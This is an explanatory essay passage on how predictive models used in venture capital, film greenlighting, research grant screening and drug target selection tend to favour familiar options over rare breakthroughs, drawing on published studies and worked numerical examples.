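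One remedy Komiyama and Noda propose is a subsidy equal to the gap between an optimistic estimate of a worker's skill and the ordinary estimate. It works like the exploration bonus, but a government pays for it. The subsidy's total cost grows with about √N if it continues forever, but hardly grows if it stops once employers have enough data for the natural variety among applicants to sustain exploration.

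Komiyama and Noda are less enthusiastic about the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. The interview gives an underrated applicant a chance to show their skill, but it can also take a place from a stronger majority applicant. They find that this problem is smaller if the rule is temporary.

The subsidy is necessary in their model because each employer hires only once, so what it learns from an unfamiliar hire benefits only later employers. A company that fills hundreds of similar jobs can itself use what it learns, so it has a reason to explore to some extent without a subsidy.

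## Film greenlighting and venture capital: picking rare hits

In film and venture capital, one breakthrough (a rare, very large success) can earn more than the rest of a portfolio combined. A firm can therefore raise its hit rate, the share of its choices that succeed, and still earn less. A model can lead a firm to this result even if it correctly estimates every project's chance of success, no outcomes are missing from its data, and its forecasts don't affect which projects succeed.

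### A portfolio of ten projects

Suppose a firm backs ten projects a year at $10 million each. A familiar project has a 60% chance of returning $20 million and otherwise returns nothing. An unusual project has a 20% chance of returning $20 million and a 10% chance of returning $150 million, and otherwise returns nothing. On average, a familiar project returns $12 million and an unusual one returns $19 million.

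| Portfolio | Expected hits | Expected breakthroughs | Expected return on $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five familiar, five unusual | 4.5 | 0.5 | $155 million |
| Ten familiar | 6 | 0 | $120 million |
| Ten familiar, with a hit rate of 70% | 7 | 0 | $140 million |
| Ten unusual | 3 | 1 | $190 million |

A model that correctly predicts whether a project will succeed gives familiar projects a 60% chance and unusual ones a 30% chance. If the firm switches from splitting its money evenly to following the model, it gets more hits, but its expected returns fall by $35 million. The model may also help the firm pick better familiar projects, as in the third row, but their hit rate would have to reach 77.5% for expected returns to match those of the mixed portfolio.

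The error comes from the label, which counts a $20 million success and a $150 million success as the same. A model trained to predict the money returned would rank unusual projects first if it could estimate how often they become breakthroughs, but estimating that rate takes a lot of data. Suppose 10% of unusual projects become breakthroughs, and this rate is the only thing the firm doesn't know about them. Unusual projects are the better investment if the rate is above about 5.3%. After 20 unusual projects, there is a 39% chance that the firm has seen at most one breakthrough, which would make unusual projects look worse than familiar ones. After 50, the chance that they look worse is 11%.

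Annual results also tend to favour the model. A firm with five unusual projects a year gets no breakthrough in 59% of years. In those years the mixed portfolio returns about $82 million on average, which is a loss, while the familiar one returns $120 million. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results would usually do better by following the model.

A higher hit rate doesn't always reduce returns, however. The expected return per project is the hit rate multiplied by the average size of a hit. In the example, the hit rate rises from 45% to 60%, but the average hit shrinks from about $34 million to $20 million, so the expected return falls. *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning* (Bissoto, 2024) applies the same reasoning to start-ups. If an investor's success rate rises from 7% to 8%, the average success can be up to one-eighth smaller before the expected return falls. To know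 whether models harm real portfolios, researchers therefore need to find out what happens to the largest successes.

### Better screening, fewer breakthroughs

Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied venture capital firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools to screen start-ups. Dozens of firms have done so, Bonelli says in the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025). Their in-house platforms track start-ups automatically and score them by extrapolating from the records of earlier ones. Firms rarely announce when they start using such a platform, so researchers have to infer the date. Bonelli used job postings to do this, according to *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024).

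Bonelli measured how familiar a start-up is by comparing the text of its business description with those of start-ups in the same industry that had already received venture capital. A high score on this measure, called backward-similarity, means investors have already tried something like it. The measure is better at capturing what a company does than how well or how differently it does it. Google, for example, would probably have counted as familiar when it raised venture capital in 1999, because investors had already backed several search engines.

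After adopting the tools, firms put a larger share of their investments into familiar businesses. They became better at picking start-ups that survived and raised more money, but only among the familiar ones. They also became less likely to back start-ups that went public or obtained highly cited patents.

Bonelli attributes this to the records, which contain enough failures for a model to learn to avoid them but few major successes. The start-ups that achieve major success may also have little in common with earlier ones. The tools therefore help investors predict the common outcomes, and investors move towards projects where that helps.

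The firms that adopted these tools might have become more cautious anyway. To test whether the tools caused the change, Bonelli used the launch of Amazon Web Services, which lets companies rent computing power instead of buying their own machines. This made software and web businesses much cheaper to start, so investors in some industries suddenly had many more start-ups to consider. Because evaluating them all by hand would have been expensive, those investors had a stronger reason to automate their screening than investors in other industries did.

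This comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after one, but it assumes that cloud computing changed investors' choices through automation. Cloud computing also changed the start-ups themselves. If the affected industries filled up with low-cost imitations of existing businesses, investors there could have backed more familiar companies without using a model. Bonelli writes, fairly cautiously, that the results "suggest these effects are causal".

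Backing fewer breakthroughs may not have lowered the firms' returns, since they also avoided more failures. The start-ups they missed may still get money from other investors, unless those investors use similar tools or avoid the same companies for other reasons.

*Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021) compared matched portfolios of start-ups from firms that did and didn't use data-driven strategies, and found that adopting such a strategy tended to increase successful exits. An exit is the point at which investors can sell their stake, usually because the company goes public or another company buys it. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Bonelli, because a successful exit isn't always a breakthrough. In Bissoto's sample of American funding rounds, 38% were for companies that another company later bought, and only 7% were for companies that later went public. Some of the acquired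 companies had failed but still had something worth selling. If a study counts acquisitions as successes, a firm could improve its record while backing fewer breakthrough companies.

### Investing outside the network

Venture capitalists traditionally find about 60% of their deals through professional contacts. Crumling asked whether data tools help them find companies their contacts would have missed. The study covers 927 American venture capital firms from 2010 to 2022 and treats a firm as data-driven from the year it hired its first data scientist or similar employee. It doesn't count data scientists hired to help start-ups the firm had already backed.

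After such a hire, firms made 15% more investments per year outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states that dominate the industry. This is about half an investment a year, which implies that a typical firm had been making just over three. Investments in areas with very little venture capital rose by 60%, but this is only about 0.15 a year, or one extra investment every six or seven years. Firms that had specialised in one industry also became about 40% more likely to invest in a different one.

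In a more recent account for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, Crumling combines distance and industry and reports that data-driven firms make about 20% more investments per year outside their usual networks, without investing more overall. The increase is largest for first-time founders, founders who didn't attend elite universities, and regions where investors had rarely gone.

A growing firm might hire a data scientist and start looking in new places at the same time, without one causing the other. Crumling therefore looked at firms that hired a venture partner instead. Those firms also made more investments, but only in the usual hubs. The results held in another test that used differences in how early firms had encountered AI and in when they had raised a new fund, since a firm with fresh money can more easily afford to hire. These checks make it fairly likely that the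 tools themselves led firms to search more widely, although a firm that chooses to hire a data scientist rather than another partner may already want to look in new places.

Investments outside the hubs were more likely to fail, but also more likely to end in an IPO or a valuation of at least $1 billion. The unusual projects in the ten-project example follow the same pattern. Investors may have chosen weaker companies in distant places along with a few excellent ones, or they may have given up sooner on struggling companies they couldn't easily visit.

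The account for ECGI describes the result more cautiously. Out-of-network start-ups were no more likely than others to get early follow-on funding, but those that survived the early rounds were more likely to achieve a major exit. Comparing only survivors can make a group look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 local start-ups survive and six become major successes, while 40 of 100 distant ones survive and five become major successes. The success rate among survivors is 10% for the local group and 12.5% for the distant one, even though the distant group produced fewer successes from the same number of investments. The 2024 draft partly eases this concern because it reports more major successes outside the hubs without restricting the result to survivors.

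According to Crumling's summary, activity in regions with little venture capital rose by roughly 10% to 30% after a data-driven firm first invested there, with more first-time funding, more investors and more innovation. One investment may have drawn attention to other local companies, in which case other firms learned from one firm's exploration. But Crumling also found that data-driven firms were good at picking regions where entrepreneurship was already growing, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

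### Do Bonelli and Crumling disagree?

Bonelli measured how much a company's business resembled earlier ones, and Crumling measured how far the company was from an investor's usual places and industries. The same investor could fit both findings. For example, a San Francisco investor could start backing a payroll-software company in Ohio, which is outside the investor's network but has a very familiar business, and stop backing a nearby laboratory that is trying something very unfamiliar, such as growing computer chips from living cells.

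The move into new industries is also consistent with this pattern, because backward-similarity compares a start-up with others in its own industry. A software investor who backs a chain of dental clinics, for example, may be new to dentistry but still be choosing a kind of business that other investors have funded many times.

The tools both find candidates and score them. Crumling focuses on the search and describes one platform that tracks more than 80 million companies, far more than anyone could meet through contacts. Bonelli focuses on the scoring that follows. A firm could look at many more companies than before and still choose the ones that most resemble past investments.

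The findings on major successes are harder to reconcile. Bonelli found that adopters became less likely to back them, while Crumling found more of them among adopters' distant investments. Both could be true, because distant investments are a minority. Suppose a firm makes 80 local investments and 20 distant ones, and 10% of each become major successes, for a total of ten. After adopting a model, it makes 76 local investments and 24 distant ones. If the success rate falls to 7% for the local ones and rises to 15% for the distant ones, the firm gets about nine major successes, fewer than before even though its distant investments did much better.

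Those success rates are invented, so the example shows only that the results are compatible. The studies may also differ because one identifies adopters from job postings and the other from the people firms hired. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to sort the same investments by both similarity and distance and check whether the successes that Crumling found were in familiar businesses. If they were, the tools would have done little for new ideas but would still have widened access to venture capital, a considerable improvement for founders in places like Ohio who would otherwise never have met an investor.

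### Investors' own blind spots

The investors who use these tools have strong habits of their own. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used French government data on companies with and without venture capital, which let them see how the kinds of company that investors rejected turned out. Using a predictive model, they found that investors backed some companies that predictably did badly and passed over others that predictably did well. Investors favoured founders who were men, had attended elite schools and were based in Paris. Such founders did succeed more often, but investors gave those traits far more weight than the difference in performance justified.

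This evidence is unusually good because most studies have no outcomes for companies that investors turned down. However, these outcomes show only how those companies did without venture capital.

Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes a similar comparison by Davenport, who followed companies from start-up training programmes. An algorithm used what investors could have known at the time, such as the founders' backgrounds and how each company made money. It identified many poor investments on which venture capitalists had spent millions of dollars.

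Human investors also avoid very unusual technology. Research summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* compared start-ups by how much their technology differed from that of others. Moderately unusual start-ups were more likely to get a first round of venture capital than either ordinary or extremely unusual ones. Investors were more willing to back very unusual technology if it was close to what they already owned. A model that favours the familiar may therefore strengthen a preference investors already have.

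### Can a model pick breakthroughs?

Bissoto argues that the loss of breakthroughs comes more from how investors use models than from what models can do. The study's main sample contains 34,902 American funding rounds from 1995 onwards. It trained several models to predict whether the start-up in each round would eventually go public. The best known, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions.

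In early funding rounds, the random forest's picks went public nearly four times as often as random picks. Compared with random selection, its picks across all rounds put 55% more money into start-ups that later went public and about half as much into ones that failed. Every start-up in the sample had raised money, so random choice among them is a reasonable stand-in for the average investor, but a good investor should easily do better.

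The models also did well at finding companies that might bring high returns. Few records show what investors earned, so Bissoto judged potential returns by comparing the money a start-up raised later with what it had already raised. Among the youngest companies, 55% of the model's picks met the study's standard for a potentially high return, compared with 41% of companies overall. This is evidence against the idea that models can only avoid risk.

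Predicting IPOs doesn't fully answer the worry about rare hits. An IPO counts as one success whether the company is worth $300 million or $300 billion, so the predictions still concern how often companies succeed rather than how large the successes are. The records also leave out every company that never received initial funding.

Bissoto also looked at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, three investors with exceptional AI skills. They released free machine-learning software in 2015 and 2016, which Bissoto takes as a sign of how advanced they were. Before 2016, at least one of them took part in about 1.2% of the funding rounds of start-ups that later went public, compared with about 6.25% afterwards. Bissoto concludes that they used AI to find highly successful companies, not merely safe ones.

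The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. The three companies may have taken part in more successful rounds because they were making more investments of every kind. They are also famous and rich and have technology that start-ups want, so good companies may have sought them out, and their backing may have helped those companies succeed. The comparison does not show that a model chose the investments. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that investors who are good at AI stop backing big winners.

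The three companies invested outside software, but Bissoto found that they tended to avoid new sectors, as the adopters Bonelli studied did.

Research may lag behind the tools it studies. The adopters in Bonelli's study used models trained on tables of past deals. Vismara, Latifi and colleagues have since examined whether language models can help select start-ups, in *Generative AI-powered venture screening*.

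### What film models take in and return

Greenlighting is a film studio's decision to finance a project. Studios have long employed readers to judge scripts, and by 2007 researchers were trying to forecast box-office revenue from screenplay text. *AI at the greenlight* (Zalipour, 2026) describes the commercial tools that followed.

ScriptBook, founded in 2015, trained its models on more than 6,500 screenplays with known box-office results. The software analyses features of a submitted script, such as its story, genre and characters, and estimates its chance of success. Cinelytic, also founded in 2015, relies more on information the user enters, such as the genre and the lead actor. An executive can swap one actor for another and see how the forecast revenue changes.

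Only filmed scripts have box-office results, and those results partly reflect marketing budgets, which tend to be larger for films that are forecast to do well. High accuracy on released films, such as the 85% reported in one study of the Chinese market, is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge the scripts studios normally reject.

In 2020 Warner Bros. announced that it would use Cinelytic's system. The stated purpose was to help executives with budgets and release plans, not to automate creative decisions. Studios may rely on such tools more than they say publicly. TheWrap, an entertainment news site, reports that Hollywood is adopting AI quietly to avoid upsetting writers and other creative workers. Even if executives use a forecast only for budgets, it can influence greenlighting, because a film that looks unprofitable at every plausible budget is unlikely to get made.

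### One script through Largo.ai

Zalipour co-wrote *Come Together*, a planned German–New Zealand film about a Syrian refugee surgeon who moves to Christchurch. A producer submitted the script to Largo.ai, a Swiss company whose software forecasts how films will perform. Zalipour studied the company's reports and how the team reacted to them.

The reports classified the script mainly as a drama and compared it with European art-house films such as *Ida*. The team found some of these comparisons apt, but other results were odd. The software rated the script 14% horror and 6% science fiction, though it contains neither, perhaps because it misclassified emotional tension and poetic images. It suggested actors of Pacific Island and American backgrounds for three racist New Zealand characters, apparently because the actors had the right build. It also identified the first act as longer than usual,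 which the writers had intended.

Zalipour concludes that such software favours what has already worked over what might work, and warns that films could become more alike if many writers followed its advice. That is plausible, but the reports on *Come Together* are weak evidence for it. The reports didn't include an estimate of how much more the film would earn if the writers changed the script, and the team left it as it was.

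Largo.ai put the film's production budget at $2.75 million and its marketing and distribution costs at $3.3 million, and forecast $12.9 million at the domestic box office plus $2.4 million from streaming. Cinemas keep a large part of ticket sales, so the profit would be much smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a producer who deferred to this forecast would have had a reason to make an unusual film about a Muslim woman, a kind of character that Zalipour says New Zealand films have rarely shown. There is no box-office result to check the forecast against. As a co-writer, Zalipour was also not a neutral judge of how well the software analyzed the story.

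### Four famous scripts

In 2026, TheWrap submitted four scripts to Quilty, a new script-scoring tool, choosing ones that had already been produced and whose results were known. Quilty scores a script's story, commercial viability, cultural resonance and ease of production, and combines these into one number out of 100. It costs $49.99 per script.

| Film | Quilty score | Recommended budget | Actual budget | Actual gross |
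|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $12 million | $15 million | $2.3 million |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $145 million | $130–145 million | $1.44 billion |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $65 million | $100 million | $369 million |
| *Die Hard* (1988) | 63 | $120 million | $28 million | over $140 million |

*Christy* ranked first, but the boxing drama had one of the worst openings ever for a film in wide release. *Sinners* won an Oscar for its script, but Quilty called its dialogue clunky and compared it unfavourably with Quentin Tarantino's work.

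The top three scores are only two points apart, so their order means little. More importantly, Quilty gave almost the same score to two films whose earnings differed by a factor of about 600. *Christy*, *Barbie* and *Sinners* all got a "conditional green light", so a studio that made every film with that rating would have made all three, but one that had money for only one film and relied entirely on the ranking would have made *Christy*.

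Quilty's way of combining scores may also disadvantage breakthroughs. *Barbie* scored well for story and cultural resonance but only 39 for execution risk, because its world would be so hard to create on screen. A combined score lets a weakness like this cancel out a great strength. That makes sense for a studio that wants to avoid failures, but much less for one that depends on occasional enormous hits. *Barbie* earned about three-quarters of the four films' combined gross, unadjusted for inflation.

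TheWrap didn't choose the films systematically, and it picked *Christy* because the film had flopped. Quilty treated each film as a 2027 or 2028 release, which was particularly unfair to *Die Hard*. One of Quilty's founders said that the tool removes identifying details so that it can evaluate each script as new. Quilty also evaluates a script, while audiences pay to see a finished film with a particular director, cast and advertising campaign. A film can therefore flop even if Quilty scored its script correctly.

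Four films are far too few to estimate Quilty's accuracy, and one script is too few to judge Largo.ai. Neither test compared studios before and after they adopted a tool, as Bonelli and Crumling did with investors, so neither can show whether these tools change which films get made. Zalipour says there is little research on their use in film development. A better test of accuracy would score several hundred scripts before their films are released, then check how many of the year's biggest hits had scored near the top.

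## Grant review: models that learn from past panels

A model for grant review usually learns to predict the scores that expert reviewers gave earlier proposals. It is trained on these scores because research funders have no figure comparable to a film's earnings. The value of a scientific project can take decades to become clear, and no single number captures it.

Reviewers score the proposals they turn down as well as the ones they back, so panel scores have few gaps, which is a big advantage over the labels in hiring or lending. But scores are only opinions, and if reviewers dislike a kind of research that would have worked, the records will contain many low scores for it. A model that predicts those scores perfectly will repeat the reviewers' mistake. Collecting more scores would only make the model reproduce their taste more accurately.

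### Four possible labels

A funder could train a model on data other than panel scores, but those data take longer to arrive and have their own distortions.

| Label | Typical wait | Who has one | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel score | Months | Every proposal that reviewers read | Includes the reviewers' likes and dislikes |
| Later funding | Several years | Researchers who keep applying | Winning one grant helps to win the next |
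| Citations | Several years | Research that somebody carried out and published | The grant pays for the work that earns the citations |
| Patents | Often longer still | Research with a commercial use | Misses most basic science |

Danielle Li, who also led the hiring study at the Fortune 500 company, and Leila Agha compared panel scores with two of the slower labels, citations and patents. They studied grants funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. Li presented this work to the agency in *How Effective is Peer Review?* (2015).

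Arturo Casadevall and colleagues then looked at only the top 20% of grants and found very little difference in later citations between the top-ranked projects and those at the 20th percentile, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Peer Review System for Awarding NIH Grants Is Flawed*. Panels could tell very good proposals from those in the bottom half, but they couldn't rank the very good ones. A funder that can afford only one proposal in ten or twenty makes its hardest choices within that top group. A model trained on panel scores may therefore be useful for removing weak proposals but nearly useless for choosing the best of the strong ones.

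### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

The best evidence that reviewers mark down new ideas comes from an experiment at a leading research university. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 researchers to review 150 medical proposals. They assigned proposals to reviewers at random, which produced 2,130 pairs and ruled out the possibility that unusual proposals went to harsher reviewers. They measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined subject keywords that no earlier publication had combined.

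Highly novel proposals got lower scores. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. A drop that size would move a proposal from the top 8% to the top 12.5%, enough to lose the grant if the funder backs one in ten. The researchers think new ideas are harder to judge, and the pattern didn't look like reviewers protecting their own interests. The experiment measured scores rather than the research that followed, so some of the novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores.

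The same evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found the opposite at the NIH, using almost 100,000 applications linked to the committees that judged them. NIH applicants usually have preliminary results, so Li could measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones by counting citations to closely related papers that appeared too soon after the review for the grant to have paid for them. Reviewers favoured applicants who worked in their own area, but they were also better at telling good projects from bad ones there. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could make decisions worse.

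The two studies measured closeness differently, and NIH reviewers may have a stake in the success of their own field, which could explain the conflicting results. A high score can reflect either knowledge or favouritism, and a model can't distinguish the two from the label alone. Favouritism can also keep people from applying. In an American Economic Association article about the study, Li describes a student from a minority or a rural institution who sees a clubby field and decides not to enter it.

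Discussion among reviewers can distort scores further. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw others' scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing lower scores than to raise it after seeing higher ones. If one reviewer loves an unusual proposal and another hates it, discussion will therefore tend to pull the final score down, and the data for a model trained on final scores will not include the first reviewer's original high score.

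Later funding combines the verdicts of many panels, but it may not be a more objective label, because winning one grant can help a researcher win others. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared applicants for the Veni, a Dutch grant for young researchers, who scored just above and just below the funding line. The two groups should have been about equally good. Over the next eight years, those just below the line won half as much grant money as those just above it, according to The Scientist's *Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. By the start of 2018, those just above the line had a 50% greater chance of being a professor, as the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports.

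A model trained on later funding would score the winners as twice as promising as the losers, although little more than luck separated the two groups. Part of the gap in later funding arose because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards. Bol questions whether funders should count earlier funding success as a sign of merit at all.

### Backing proposals that divide reviewers

Some funders deliberately depart from the average score. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy technology, lets individual programme directors choose projects after reading outside reviews. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records to compare those choices with a ranking by reviewers. Directors tended to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed more, and seemed to prefer those described as "creative". *Uncertainty and individual discretion in allocating research funds*, an earlier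 version of the study, reports that disagreement helped a proposal most when at least one reviewer thought highly of it.

This fits a first-hand account of ARPA-E's selection process in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Attacks on ARPA-E Endanger US Energy Innovation*. Directors looked for ideas that scientists had not studied heavily and kept the proposals that at least one reader was extremely enthusiastic about. Each director made the final choices in their own area and defended them to the agency's leaders.

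Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a scale from 1 to 8. One gets 6, 6 and 6, and the other gets 8, 7 and 2. The averages are 6 and 5.7. A funder that ranks by average picks the first, while an ARPA-E director might pick the second. A model that learns only from averages can't make the director's choice, because an average of 5.7 looks the same whether the reviewers were divided or mildly unimpressed.

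The directors' preference works rather like an exploration bonus, since it gives uncertain proposals a better chance. The match isn't exact, because the exploring résumé screener gave its bonus to applicants with few precedents in its data, whereas reviewers with different tastes can disagree about even a familiar idea.

Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in short-term project performance. This is encouraging, but ARPA-E exists to find transformational technology, and short-term results can't show whether this approach helps it find more. The directors' taste isn't unusual among scientists. When Shrader and co-authors (2023) asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects, they preferred those that divided reviewers.

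### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening model

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses AI to reject some proposals before expert review. Its health programme funds research in Spain and Portugal and has backed about one proposal in twenty for most of its history. Reviewers complained that they were spending time on immature proposals, so the foundation built a system to identify those unlikely to succeed.

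*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses three language models pretrained on biomedical text. The models learned from the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores, without any personal data. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes. In 2023 the bottom class was for predicted scores below 5.54 out of 8. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class, which reduces the risk of unfair rejections. But the models all learned from the same scores, so they can share the reviewers' blind spots.

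Two experienced reviewers then read every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, it goes on to full review.

In 2022 the foundation secretly ran the system alongside its normal process, so every proposal still got a full review. It then put the system into use. The figures for 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a report in *Nature*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by reviewers | Rejected | Full review of the rejected proposals |
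|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 trial | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | Yes, and the foundation funded one |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | No |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | No |

*Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes the screen as highly accurate because only one of the 86 proposals it rejected was funded. But at a success rate of 5%, 86 proposals picked at random would have included only about four that the foundation funded, and one or none about one time in 20. The screen probably does find weak proposals, by the panel's standards, but its apparent 99% accuracy is mostly due to how few proposals win.

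The funded project that the system rejected was unusual for the programme. Remote reviewers had given it mixed reviews because they thought its impact would be too local, but it still reached the interviews and won funding. The two screening reviewers also wrongly discarded another project that later won funding, which the models had not flagged. Its description was also very different from those that normally succeed. Reviewers reading quickly therefore made the same kind of mistake as the models, and full review corrected both. Replacing careful review with quick screening may be a greater danger than using a model.

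The foundation tells its screening reviewers that the models may flag proposals for being too innovative and that reviewers should rescue such proposals. The reviewers replied that knowing the algorithm had already rejected a proposal could influence them. They still rescued 26% of flagged proposals in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025, so they were not just approving whatever the models recommended. They also suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the screen, which the foundation has declined for now.

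#### What happens to the rejected proposals

The yearly retraining is the most worrying part of the design. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that when the foundation updates its models, proposals screened out earlier will count as examples of the bottom class "despite having no score". A wrongly rejected proposal then counts against similar proposals later, much as applicants without an interview counted as failures in Cowgill's experiment. The rescued proposals get real scores, so they can correct some of these errors, as the recruiters' inconsistent choices did in that experiment.

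The handbook says that the system evaluates itself, since each rejected proposal is a "win" in which two experts agreed with the model. Their agreement can't reveal a mistake that the experts and the model share. The foundation got one useful check in 2023, when proposals flagged by only one or two of the models went through normal review. Only one reached the interviews, and it didn't win a grant. But these were the borderline cases, and the published accounts describe no full review since the 2022 trial of proposals that the whole process rejected.

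Applicants can opt out of the AI screening, according to the handbook, but in 2024 they could not appeal a rejection. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars the leaders of a proposal rejected at this early stage from leading one in the next round. This rule may discourage weak applications, but it also delays the chance for different reviewers to correct an error.

Nobody outside the foundation can say whether its system has made the research it funds less novel. Boudreau and colleagues found that human reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores, and it is reasonable to infer that a model trained on such scores would do the same. The foundation's warning and the unusual project it nearly lost support that inference, but they don't measure the effect. Before the trial, the foundation checked its past evaluations for biases such as gender and geography and found no systematic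 ones, but that is little evidence of how they treated novelty.

Researchers could use the 2022 data to test directly whether the models add to reviewers' penalty on novel proposals or merely copy it, because all 546 proposals have both a model prediction and a full set of reviews. They could score each proposal's novelty from its keywords, as Boudreau and colleagues did, and check whether the models flagged the novel ones more often than reviewers marked them down.

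### Trials and rules at other funders

Most funders that use AI in grant review use it to find reviewers. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, software compares the text of each proposal with the titles and abstracts of potential reviewers' publications, and scientific officers check the matches. *Funding by Algorithm* reports that the best version of the software agreed with human choices 92% of the time in the life sciences and 68% in the social sciences and humanities. The software doesn't reject proposals, so there are no rejected ones to check. It can still affect who wins, because Boudreau and colleagues found that a reviewer's closeness to the subject changes the score, as did Li.

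UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, is moving cautiously towards AI in assessment. Its current policy, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, forbids reviewers to use generative AI except to polish their language. In December 2025 a review for UKRI, the Innovation Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, accepted AI for administrative work such as pre-screening but opposed it for peer review and final decisions. But pre-screening can itself be the final decision, as it was for 76 applicants under the "la Caixa" system in 2025.

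In September 2026 UKRI announced that it would explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial. According to *Improving the funding service*, the trial will compare AI assessments of past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review* reports that UKRI is opening data on up to 2,000 proposals for such research. In one resulting project, the Open University is testing AI as a filter for weak proposals and as an extra reviewer, using both funded and unfunded applications.

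Such trials can't harm applicants, because the decisions have already been made and people still make new ones. But, as in hiring, an AI that is compared with old decisions scores well by agreeing with the people who made them. UKRI could learn more by following up proposals that the AI would have funded and the panel rejected, perhaps with Li's method of looking for related papers that the grant could not have paid for.

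American agencies have focused on generative AI rather than predictive models. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues note that the NIH forbids reviewers to use generative AI to analyse proposals or write their reviews, because of worries about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. The National Science Foundation (NSF) told its reviewers in December 2023 not to upload proposals to AI tools that it hadn't approved. Skillen reports in *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* that the NIH told applicants in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, while the NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. These rules provide no evidence about how a screening model would treat unusual proposals.

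### Proposals written with AI

Funders are under growing pressure to automate review because applicants use AI too. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* points out that AI agents can now draft a proposal from a researcher's publications and examples of successful grants. Proposals may therefore start to resemble past winners before any reviewer or model has scored them. Skillen reports a study that found language models made research proposals less original.

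Old scores also become a worse guide to new proposals. For the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, a European programme for early-career researchers, the share of proposals with high scores followed a steady trend from 2018 to 2024, then jumped in 2025. Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula found this pattern, and Munger's *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* attributes the jump to AI. A model trained on the earlier proposals may have learned to associate clumsy writing with weak science. Once nearly everyone can submit polished text, that signal mostly disappears, and the model may be left to penalise subjects or methods that past panels rarely scored well.

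## Drug pipelines: data that favours well-studied targets

Research grants pay for much of the biology that drug companies build on, so a funder's preference for familiar topics can affect the companies' data years later. To develop a drug, a company first chooses a target, usually a protein made by a particular gene. It then looks for a molecule that acts on the target, tests that molecule in the laboratory and in animals, and begins human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the trial phases using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people to check its safety and dose, and about 70% of drugs move on. In Phase 2, they check whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and about a third move on. In Phase 3, they compare it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients.

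Companies use models to choose targets, molecules and the diseases to treat. The choice of target matters most for exploration, because a company that picks the wrong gene may not find out until Phase 2. An employer can interview an unusual applicant for the price of an hour, but a drug can take up to 15 years and $2.6 billion to develop, as Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

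### Where the data are thick

Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and scientists concentrate on a small share of them. In research discussed in *Human genes* (Dunham, 2018), Stoeger and colleagues found that the 16% of genes with publications before 1991 accounted for 49% of publications in 2015. They could predict fairly well how much scientists had published on a gene from features that make it easy to study, such as its length and the amount of its protein that cells produce. The same features helped predict which genes already had drugs targeting them. Scientists favoured genes that were more likely to matter for disease, but this explained only part of the imbalance.

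A model can reproduce this imbalance in its rankings without making any error. If ten of 19,000 genes matter for a disease, a sensible starting estimate of the chance that an unstudied gene matters is about 0.05%. A well-studied gene with only modest evidence will score far higher. One of the unstudied genes may be the best target, but the model cannot identify it.

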